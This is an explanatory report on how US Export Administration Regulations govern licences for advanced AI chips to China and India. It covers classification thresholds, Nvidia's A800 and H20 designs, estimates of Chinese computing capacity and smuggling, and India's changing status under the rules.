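# US export licences for AI chips to China and India, and the validated end-user conditions that stood in for them

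## How does US law decide whether a chip needs an export licence?

The United States controls exports of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian and dual-use (both civilian and military) goods, software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and runs these rules. Most goods can be exported without a licence, but sellers must get the government's permission before sending certain chips to certain destinations. China has been the main target of the chip controls since October 2022, whereas India is a US defence partner. China and India are the only countries where a company can be a general validated end-user, meaning that the US government has approved it in advance to receive listed items at listed sites without individual licences.

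Congress gave BIS its main powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act allows BIS to list controlled items, require licences for them, and change the rules without the public notice and comment period that US agencies must normally provide. This is one reason the chip controls change so quickly. BIS's January and November 2026 rules on advanced chips both took effect the day they were published.

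### What the regulations cover

BIS's *Part 732*, which guides exporters through the rest of the EAR, lays out 29 steps. The first steps determine whether an item is "subject to the EAR". Under BIS's *Part 734*, that phrase covers everything physically in the United States, everything of US origin anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made goods. A foreign product generally falls under the regulations if controlled US content makes up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% if it is going to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria. For some products, any amount of US content is enough. The foreign direct product rules also cover certain items made abroad with specified US technology or software, or in a plant that is itself a product of such technology.

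Nvidia and AMD design their AI chips in the United States, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, and a finished chip can reach a customer in Asia without entering the United States. A direct product rule for advanced computing items keeps these chips subject to the EAR. BIS preserved that rule's worldwide reach when it overhauled the controls in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

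An item can be subject to the EAR and still need no licence. "Subject to the EAR" means that BIS has jurisdiction over the item, as it does over an office chair in a Chicago warehouse. A licence requirement has to come from another provision.

The EAR also distinguish between kinds of movement. Shipping a server from California to Singapore is an export. Sending it on to Malaysia is a reexport, a shipment from one foreign country to another. If the Malaysian recipient then sells it to a second Malaysian company, or puts it to a different use, that is a transfer (in-country), a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country. Each of these can need its own licence. A shipment that merely passes through Singapore on its way to China counts as an export to China.

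These definitions can determine whether BIS approves an application. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule, made approval easier for some chip sales to China, but only for exports from the United States. BIS kept the old, stricter standard for reexports, in-country transfers and exports from abroad. The easier standard would therefore not apply to a chip shipped straight from a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese buyer.

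### Classification and destination

After establishing that an item is subject to the EAR, an exporter classifies it using the Commerce Control List, a BIS catalogue in which every entry has an export control classification number (ECCN). BIS's *Part 738* explains how to read an ECCN. In 3A090, the ECCN for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment, assemblies and components. Computers that contain such chips have the ECCN 4A090, where the 4 stands for computers. The last three digits usually indicate the reason for the control, and 000 to 099 are assigned to national security, but BIS put the main licence requirement for AI chips in its section on regional stability. Performance thresholds determine which chips fall under 3A090.

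Items that match no entry on the list are classified as EAR99, and most of them can be exported to most countries without a licence. Exporters may classify their own products or ask BIS to do it. A company that misclassifies a product still needs any licence the correct classification requires.

For most listed items, the exporter then checks the Commerce Country Chart, which lists countries down the side and reasons for control across the top. An X in a cell means that an item controlled for that reason needs a licence for that country, unless an exception applies. BIS gives the example of a hypothetical $10,000 item being exported to Chad, whose ECCN carries national security and anti-terrorism controls. The chart has an X for Chad in the relevant national security column but not in the anti-terrorism column. One X is enough, so the exporter needs a licence unless an exception applies.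 The exception for low-value shipments does not apply because its limit for this item is $5,000.

For some ECCNs, the exporter has to check a particular section of the EAR instead of the chart. The main licence requirement for AI chips is in one of these sections, which identifies most destinations by Country Group. BIS uses these lists of countries throughout the regulations, and a country can be in several. Four of the groups matter most for China and India.

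| Country Group | Basis of the list | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| D:1 | National security concerns | Yes | No |
| D:4 | Missile technology concerns | Yes | No |
| D:5 | US arms embargo | Yes | No |
| A:5 | Partners with access to broader licence exceptions | No | Yes |

These positions are current as of the August 2026 text of BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*. China is also in D:3, the group for chemical and biological weapons concerns, while India does not appear in Group D at all. BIS takes the members of D:5 from the State Department's list of arms-embargoed countries, and if the two lists differ, the State Department's prevails. Hong Kong counts as part of China for these purposes. Macau is outside D:5, which is why the chip rules often refer to "Macau or a destination specified in Country Group D:5".

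BIS's *U.S.-India Major Defense Partners* (2018) added India to A:5 in August 2018. The rule also recognized India's membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods.

The licence requirement for AI chips currently covers destinations in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will divert chips. China is in all three groups, while India is in none of them and is not one of the five added countries.

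### The buyer and the use

A shipment that doesn't need a licence because of its destination can still need one because of who will receive it. The best-known tool is the Entity List, in part 744 of the EAR, which names foreign companies, institutions and people who may not receive specified items without a licence. When BIS added Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics (HK) in September 2025, it required a licence for every item subject to the EAR and listed the company under China, Singapore and Taiwan. A rule from the same month would extend this kind of control to affiliates of listed companies, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

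BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance in May 2026 that a business headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country needs a licence for the most advanced chips even at a site in another country. This would apply, for example, to a Chinese company's data centre in India.

Part 744 also contains end-use controls, which require a licence based on how the recipient will use an item. They cover activities such as building supercomputers and making advanced chips. Since November 2026, they have also covered running data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. These controls also apply to EAR99 items unless a particular control excludes them.

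Many of these controls depend on what the exporter knows. BIS lets a seller rely on what the buyer has told it unless there is a "red flag", such as an order that makes no sense for the buyer's business or a request for 120-volt equipment in a country that runs on 220 volts. The seller must then inquire further. A company cannot protect itself by telling its sales staff not to ask where the goods are going. Anyone who knows that a violation is about to occur may not sell, ship or finance the goods.

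### Exceptions and applications

If any of these tests produces a licence requirement, the exporter may still be able to ship without applying for a licence. A licence exception is a standing permission to ship if conditions on the item, country, recipient and use are met. An exporter who qualifies for several exceptions may choose among them. Exceptions mostly apply to requirements based on the item and its destination, and are generally unavailable when the requirement is based on the recipient or the use. Exporters can also ship without an application under validated end-user status, but only if the government has approved the particular recipient.

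In the electronic filing for a US export, the exporter enters a code showing whether the shipment is going under a licence, under a licence exception or as "no license required". By entering the code for an exception, the exporter certifies that the shipment meets the exception's terms.

If no other authorisation covers the export, the exporter applies to BIS, which reviews the application with other agencies. They follow the licence review policy that the EAR set for the transaction. This can be a presumption of denial, a presumption of approval, or case-by-case review, which starts from neither. A single transaction can require more than one review, because each X on the Country Chart brings its own. Licences often carry conditions, and breaching one is itself a violation of the EAR.

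### Three ways to loosen a control

BIS can make trade easier at three points in this process. Press reports that a country or company has been "cleared" to buy chips often don't make clear which one has changed.

In 2018 BIS removed the licence requirement for India under one of the national security columns of the Country Chart. Wiggin's *Recent Rule Reduces Export License Requirements for India*, a law firm's summary, describes the change as widening the range of US goods that could go to India without a licence. Exporters of those goods could still need a licence if the buyer or the use raised a separate problem.

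BIS can keep a licence requirement but soften its policy for reviewing applications, as its January 2026 rule did for China. Until then, BIS had reviewed applications to sell advanced AI chips there under a presumption of denial, which the law firm Fenwick said made refusal almost certain. The rule moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to case-by-case review, provided that the applicant certifies, among other things, that US customers will not face delays and that an independent US laboratory will test the chips. Every such sale still needs a licence, which BIS can refuse. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval.

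BIS can also authorize particular trade in advance without changing the licence requirement or the review policy. In 2024 its list of validated end-users included Advanced Micro Devices China, a subsidiary of the US chip designer AMD. The company could receive certain chip-related software and technology without individual licences. Another firm in the same city that wanted the same software would have had to rely on an exception or apply for a licence. Validated end-user status therefore benefits a company only for items that would otherwise need a licence.

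## Why do advanced AI chips need a licence for China?

Until the second half of 2022, US companies could sell their best AI chips to most civilian buyers in China without a licence. On 7 October 2022, BIS released *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule that created ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090 for such chips and computers and required a licence to send them to China or transfer them within it. BIS set a presumption of denial for most applications, but expected the new requirements to add about 1,600 applications a year.

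BIS took comments only after issuing the rule. When some companies asked for more notice of future rules, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts.

### The government's argument

The argument for requiring a licence has four premises: advanced chips make capable AI possible, such AI helps China's military and intelligence services, nobody can reliably separate China's civilian buyers from its military ones, and China cannot soon make equivalent chips itself. Critics have disputed all four, and a licence requirement for a whole country is hard to defend if any of them is badly wrong.

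Developers train large AI models by running huge numbers of simple calculations on thousands of chips at once, so faster chips allow bigger training runs in the same time. In 2022 BIS described the chips mainly as a source of data-processing power for AI and supercomputers. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS explicitly linked them to training and said that models trained on advanced chips could improve weapons and surveillance systems.

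Critics respond that hardware matters less than this implies. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes growing use of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) that need relatively little computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI. A country with few chips could therefore still supply a handful of leading labs by leaving everyone else short.

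But that would leave fewer chips for running experiments and serving customers. Developers with more chips can use efficient methods too. A shortage probably slows a country's AI development rather than stopping it, and whether that is enough depends on how long a delay the US government wants.

BIS said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to run autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar and signals intelligence. It also cited the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and AI tools for monitoring citizens. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disputed the military claims in a CNN interview in July 2025. He argued that China's armed forces would not build on American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time.

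Past experience counts against Huang's argument. In 2015 BIS found that China's National University of Defense Technology had used US-origin processors and boards in two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which BIS believed were being used for nuclear weapons work. So at least one military institution had accepted the risk. But this is weaker evidence about AI chips than about supercomputers, because simulating a nuclear explosion takes high-precision arithmetic, while AI chips get most of their speed from low-precision arithmetic.

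The premise about buyers rests on "military-civil fusion", a Chinese national strategy to remove barriers between the defence industry and civilian research and business. Older US controls on military uses generally applied only when a seller knew about the use, and BIS argued that fusion made this much harder to know. BIS had already put 28 Chinese organisations involved in supercomputing and AI on the Entity List between 2015 and 2021, but concluded that naming buyers one at a time was not enough.

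One objection to a country-wide rule is that it also restricts hospitals, game studios and universities. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's complaint that the October 2022 rule was overly broad and would damage American industry. BIS replied that it wanted the controls to be as focused as possible, and it narrowed some of them in 2023.

BIS's argument about resale is stronger than its argument about military-civil fusion. A national strategy does not prove that a particular company supplies the army, but any company can resell a server or rent it out, and the original seller may never find out. BIS's January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review for weaker chips, so BIS now accepts that it can vet some Chinese buyers.

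The same constituent predicted that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American suppliers. This prediction bears on the last premise, which BIS relied on but also tried to make true. The October 2022 rule also restricted the equipment China would need to make advanced chips, because a ban on buying them achieves little if China can make its own.

Some in China say the controls have failed. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a claim by an executive at Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer, that domestic firms have largely overcome the US restrictions. Hugging Face also found that Chinese chips had begun to run popular models and were starting to power training. A related objection is that the controls gave China a reason to build its own chip industry. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced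 Computing* (2024) responds that Chinese leaders had sought an "independent and controllable" semiconductor industry for decades. That goal predates the controls, but losing access to American chips probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic ones.

Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable compared with CUDA, Nvidia's standard tools for programming its chips. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

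### How BIS drew the line

Under the October 2022 test, a chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions. It had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with chips other than its memory. It also had to have a processing performance score of at least 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation.

Bit length is the number of binary digits used to represent each number. Chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length keeps a manufacturer from changing the score by quoting a different format. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The calculation uses the highest speed the manufacturer advertises, but leaves out the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros.

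The link speed mattered because training a large model requires dividing the work among many chips, which must constantly exchange results. If the links are slow, the chips sit idle waiting for data.

Nvidia's A100 was just powerful enough to need a licence. Nvidia lists it at 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. In November 2022, a month after the rule, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same processing speed, but Nvidia had cut the links to 400 gigabytes a second, so it needed no licence under the new test. Nvidia later sold the H800, a version of the faster H100 with similarly reduced links.

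BIS closed this route in October 2023. As a summary in the National Law Review explains, it dropped link speed from the test, kept the performance threshold and added a threshold for performance density. The performance score became total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Manufacturers conventionally count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. An exporter can therefore usually multiply the speed on the datasheet by the bit length.

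Performance density relates that score to the size of the chip:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area includes only dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that manufacturers use for advanced chips. Without a density test, a company could have split one powerful processor into several small ones, each with a TPP below 4,800, and sold them together.

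A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any row of this table.

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Paragraph b applies only to chips designed or marketed for data centres. Under a BIS licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, an exporter can ship these less powerful chips to China if it notifies BIS in advance and BIS does not object.

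The density limits are hard to avoid. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon to get its density below 1.6, nearly twice the area of the largest single die that current equipment can normally print. A TPP of 2,400 is therefore effectively a ceiling for a data-centre chip on one die.

The next table applies both tests to four Nvidia chips. The speeds are for the versions built into servers, and the density figures use die areas of 826 square millimetres for the A100 and A800 and 814 for the H100 and H20.

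| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Caught in October 2022? | Caught in October 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. This time it kept the fast links, which BIS no longer counted, and cut the processing speed. The H20's TPP is 32 points, or 1.3%, below the 2,400 threshold. At 300 trillion operations per second instead of 296, it would have fallen under 3A090.b.

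By TPP, the H20 has only 15% of the H100's performance. But neither test measured memory. The H20 has more memory than the original H100 (96 gigabytes against 80) and can read it faster. Memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a trained model, so the H20 was much more useful for that work than its TPP suggests. Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence until April 2025, when the US government told the company it would need one.

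### Buyers, memory and foundries

The October 2023 rule introduced a licence requirement based on the buyer's headquarters, so that a Chinese company could not avoid the controls by taking delivery in another country. The requirement covers companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, such as China, and subsidiaries whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. For example, a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Frankfurt needs a licence for chips that a German company in the same city could buy without one.

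BIS also extended the destination-based licence requirement from China and Macau to all countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of US partners. Applications for destinations outside Macau and D:5 got a presumption of approval, unless the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS wanted to know where chips sold to these destinations were going, but it generally did not intend to stop the sales.

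The headquarters rule depends on who receives the chips, and a Chinese company that rents computing power from a foreign data centre receives none. BIS did not create a specific control on large-scale renting until November 2026.

In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit next to an AI processor and supply it with data at very high speed. BIS said that advanced AI models need the memory capacity and bandwidth HBM provides, and that such models could support cyberattacks, mass surveillance and weapons development by non-experts. The leading makers of HBM are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Chinese chip designers had been buying it abroad for their own processors, which competed with the American chips that BIS was keeping out of China.

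The new paragraph, 3A090.c, covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density (the stack's bandwidth divided by its area) above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A typical stack of HBM3, a generation introduced in 2022, delivers about 819 gigabytes per second from little more than 100 square millimetres, or a density of about 7. BIS set the limit low enough to cover every type of HBM then in production. The paragraph does not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so it did not affect the H20. Companies had to comply from 31 December 2024.

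Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, may not know how a customer will package a die or what the finished product will do. In 2020, US rules largely cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. But in October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die that TSMC had made, apparently for another Chinese customer.

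BIS responded on 16 January 2025 with a rule requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made with advanced production methods (roughly the 16-nanometre generation or newer) falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. The chip needs a licence for China unless someone overcomes that presumption. Previously, a foundry could rely largely on what the customer told it about a chip's performance.

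The rule's presumption does not apply if the designer is on BIS's approved list or qualifies as an authorized designer. Other designers can overcome it if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Transistor count is a crude substitute for performance, but a manufacturer can estimate it from the die without trusting the customer. Most phone processors fall under the limit, while the A100 has about 54 billion transistors and the H100 about 80 billion. The limit rises in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

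BIS tightened this system in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, designers that are neither approved nor authorized now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption, and the remaining ways depend on where they or their ultimate parents are based.

### How much computing power does China have?

Researchers usually compare countries' AI computing power in H100-equivalents. To calculate these, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. This measure ignores memory, links between chips and software, where Chinese chips are often weaker. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same measure and cautions that operations per second are an incomplete measure of computing power.

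Estimates of China's share range from about 5% to 15%, partly because they count different things.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimated that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the combined computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. Each of the largest US cloud companies owned a larger share, and the Chinese share had fallen over time. The estimate includes Huawei's chips but not smuggled ones, and it counts rented computing power as belonging to the cloud company that owns the chips.

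In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China made itself. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an older Epoch AI estimate of about 70% for the United States and roughly 15% for China.

China's own figures don't settle the question. Tao reports that a Chinese industry conference put the national total at 788 exaflops of 16-bit computing in June 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second). If that figure is comparable with Nvidia's specifications, it equals roughly 800,000 H100s. But a national total can include old or scattered chips that are of little use for training a large model.

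All these estimates put the United States ahead by a factor of about 5 to 14. They do not show how much of the gap is due to the licence requirement, because American companies also spend far more on data centres. The best evidence that the controls matter is that Chinese buyers want more chips than they can get. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that three million Nvidia H200 chips, if the US allowed their export to China in 2026, would provide more computing power than China could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029.

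### Huawei's data centre and chip output

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on and around the buildings. From the type, size and number of units, they worked out how much heat the buildings could shed, and so how much power the computers inside could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for dense AI hardware, with room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

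The estimate of which chips were inside was based on Huawei's chip sales over time and the assumption that chips took four months to go from sale to operation. The three buildings already running had an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, compared with about 2.5 times for Nvidia's newer B200 and B300. The total was 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

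The estimate for Horinger is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. A search of other Chinese sites using public sources and satellite images found only two that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, though it could have missed a secret or well-disguised facility.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site's fourth building will start operating in late December 2026, bringing the site to 104,000 H100-equivalents. A fifth, with newer Ascend 950 chips, should bring it to 141,000 in early 2028, at a total cost of about $13.3 billion.

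By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 Ascend 910C and 600,000 Ascend 910B chips. The 910Cs together are equivalent to about 690,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone uses about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, also for Epoch AI, multiplied the number of chips by the performance of each and concluded that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests a gap of more than 200 times, because it says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. Some of the difference may come from comparing Huawei's present output with Nvidia's future output. Stockpiles may also matter, because counting chips made with foreign memory bought before December 2024 gives a higher estimate of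 Huawei's output than counting only what China can make alone.

Memory is currently Huawei's tightest constraint. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei in 2026, and that this will fall to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. By then, however, Nvidia should get about nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei, making the overall gap about 100 times. If Huawei then smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory, it would have eleven times as much memory as before but still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

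This supports BIS's premise that China cannot soon replace American chips, at least in quantity. It also suggests that the memory and equipment controls account for much of the limit on Huawei's output, since a licence requirement for finished chips would not by itself have kept that output down.

### Smuggling

The ownership estimate of 5% leaves out chips that entered China illegally. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that smugglers moved more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024, and stresses how uncertain it is. An A100 is worth a little under a third of an H100 by the 8-bit measure, so 100,000 chips would equal between 32,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the mix. The upper figure is more than Horinger has. Press reports put the value of smuggled shipments in 2025 at several billion dollars.

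The largest public controversy concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* says the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 on suspicion of routing chips to China. The case later moved to the Justice Department, according to unnamed officials quoted in the *New York Times*. As of 1 December 2026, there were no public charges or court filings, and the Commerce Department said it had acted "strictly by the book".

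Huang testified in Congress that week and, after 11 hours of hearings, admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said the company had not known, according to Gioino (2026), in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*. Nvidia's knowledge matters legally because Singapore was outside the destination-based licence requirement until November 2026, so a sale there generally needed a licence only if the buyer or the final destination triggered another rule. A Republican senator has asked for the letters that the Commerce Department sent to Nvidia, which could show whether the department had warned the company. Senators from both parties questioned Huang about smuggling the next day, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

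Smuggling on this scale weakens the controls but does not make them useless. Even 100,000 H100s a year is small compared with the millions of H100-equivalents that American companies own. Smuggling could matter more for military use, because an army may need far fewer chips than a company that serves hundreds of millions of customers. The controls are therefore better suited to limiting the size of China's AI industry than to keeping every advanced chip away from its armed forces.

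### The gap between Chinese and US models

Chinese AI models are much closer to American ones than one would expect from the hardware figures. The gap between the two countries' top models is 2.7 percentage points in Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, according to *US vs China*, a website that collects statistics on the two countries. In early 2023 it was between 17.5 and 31.6 points. The site also cites an Epoch AI dataset from March 2025 that showed 850,000 H100-equivalents in US computing clusters and 110,000 in Chinese ones, but covered only 10–20% of the world total.

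A small gap in test scores can hide a larger one in practice, because scores bunch together when most leading models do well on a test, and they don't measure how many customers a company can serve or how many experiments it can run. Chinese developers also trained on Nvidia chips that they had bought legally, including A800s, H800s and H20s, and on others that were smuggled or rented. The narrowing of the gap since 2023 therefore doesn't show how well China would have done under a strict ban from the start, though it is evidence against any claim that the licence requirement has kept Chinese models far behind. There is much stronger evidence that the requirement has limited the amount of computing power in China.

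## Has an AI chip ever needed a licence to go to India?

BIS has never enforced a rule that required a licence for an AI chip simply because it was going to India. But the EAR contained such a requirement from January 2025 to November 2026, under the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement for the most advanced chips to the whole world.

| Period | Licence needed because the chip was going to India? |
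|---|---|
| Before 7 October 2022 | BIS had no ECCN for AI chips, though some powerful computers needed a licence |
| 7 October 2022 to 12 January 2025 | No |
| 13 January to 14 May 2025 | Yes on paper, but exporters did not have to comply yet |
| 15 May 2025 to 18 November 2026 | Yes on paper, but BIS did not enforce it |
| Since 19 November 2026 | No |

Throughout the period since 2022, some buyers and uses in India have required a licence for other reasons.

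### Computer controls and the 1998 sanctions

Long before AI chips existed, the United States restricted sales of fast computers to India because engineers could use them to design nuclear weapons and missiles. In the 1980s India asked for a large Cray supercomputer, but the US government approved only a smaller model for weather forecasting. India then set up a state computing centre, C-DAC, which built a supercomputer by 1991. Critics of the chip controls on China now argue that refusing to sell chips will also encourage China to build its own.

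In 1996 the US government sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports and put India in the third, along with China, Pakistan and Russia. Without an individual licence, civilian buyers in that tier could receive computers that performed up to 7 billion theoretical operations a second, and military buyers up to 2 billion. A single A100 chip performs 9.7 trillion 64-bit operations a second, more than 1,000 times the civilian limit, although the two measures are not identical. The government raised the limits repeatedly because ordinary computers kept exceeding them.

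India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and the United States announced sanctions on 18 June. That November, the Bureau of Export Administration, BIS's predecessor, added them to the EAR in *India and Pakistan Sanctions and Other Measures* (1998). The rule set a policy of denying export licences to any Indian buyer for goods controlled for nuclear or missile reasons.

In the same rule, the Bureau of Export Administration (1998) put Indian government bodies and companies involved in nuclear or missile work on the Entity List, along with military organisations. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Dual-use Export Control Sanctions* (1998), the listed military organisations faced outright denial for most goods controlled for nuclear or missile reasons, but a slightly less strict presumption of denial for computers.

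President George W. Bush waived the sanctions on 22 September 2001. On 1 October, the Bureau of Export Administration's *India and Pakistan* (2001) ended the policy of denying export licences and restored licence exceptions for goods controlled for nuclear or missile reasons, but not for buyers still on the Entity List.

### How India became a favoured destination

In November 2010 President Barack Obama and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to cooperate more closely on export controls. BIS carried out the first part of the agreement in January 2011 with *U.S.-India Bilateral Understanding* (2011). It took nine Indian organisations off the Entity List and removed India from Country Groups D:2, D:3 and D:4, which cover nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile concerns. It also added India to A:2, the group for members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, although India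 did not join until 2016.

In 2015 BIS stopped requiring a licence to send India most goods controlled under the crime control columns or the second regional stability column of the Country Chart. BIS was satisfied that India would not let buyers reexport these goods without a licence.

In January 2017 BIS (2017) adopted a general policy of approving licence applications for goods going to India that it controlled only for national security or regional stability reasons. The policy covered civil and military uses, and applied to most military goods under the EAR, as long as nobody would use the goods for nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons activities. The goods had to be for use in India or by its government, for return to the United States, or for reexport to a country in A:5. BIS also began to let validated end-users in India use the goods they received for military purposes,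 which it still prohibited in China.

The law firm Akin Gump explains in *U.S.-India Partnership* (2017) that BIS had previously reviewed such applications case by case, and that the new policy removed no licence requirements. An exporter still had to apply and wait, but could expect approval. The policy was similar in scope to Strategic Trade Authorization, a licence exception that lets close US partners receive many sensitive goods without an application. India got full access to that exception in August 2018, when BIS moved it to Country Group A:5.

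These changes later mattered for AI chips, although BIS made them for other reasons. BIS later put the main licence requirement for the chips under regional stability, one of the two categories in the 2017 policy, and used Country Groups to decide where it applied.

### The 2022 and 2023 chip rules

The October 2022 rule required a licence for AI chips going to China, but not for those going to India. The October 2023 rule extended the requirement to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. This did not cover India, which had left D:4 in 2011 and would have been exempt anyway because it was in A:5. The United Arab Emirates was in D:4 and in neither A:5 nor A:6, so chips going there needed a licence.

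The chip rules therefore did not require a licence for an Indian company such as Tata or Reliance to buy H100s. Some products also fell under another entry on the Commerce Control List, for example because of their encryption functions, and could need a licence or a licence exception under that entry.

The most important remaining requirement depended on where the buyer was headquartered. From October 2023, the Indian subsidiary of the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi would have needed a licence for an H100 that an Indian phone maker could buy without one. BIS would also have reviewed its application under the strict policy for Chinese companies, not the favourable one for India.

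Exporters also needed a licence for many sales to Indian organisations on the Entity List. These included the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, India's main nuclear research laboratory, until BIS removed it and two other nuclear bodies from the list in January 2025. Exporters also needed a licence if they knew the chips were for a prohibited use, such as designing nuclear weapons. An Indian buyer needed a licence to reexport its chips to China or Russia.

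### What would the AI Diffusion Rule have required?

BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 15 January 2025, five days before the Biden administration left office. The rule took effect on 13 January, but exporters did not have to comply with its chip provisions until 15 May. It required a licence to send chips in 3A090.a, or computers containing them, to any country. BIS kept the older country list for the weaker data-centre chips in 3A090.b, so these never needed a licence for India.

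BIS had tried to stop even small numbers of chips from reaching China and a few other countries. It now also wanted to limit large shipments to everyone else, because training the most advanced AI models requires very large clusters of chips. It cited credible reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries with no licence requirement. A worldwide licence requirement would also have let BIS see where the chips were going and impose security conditions.

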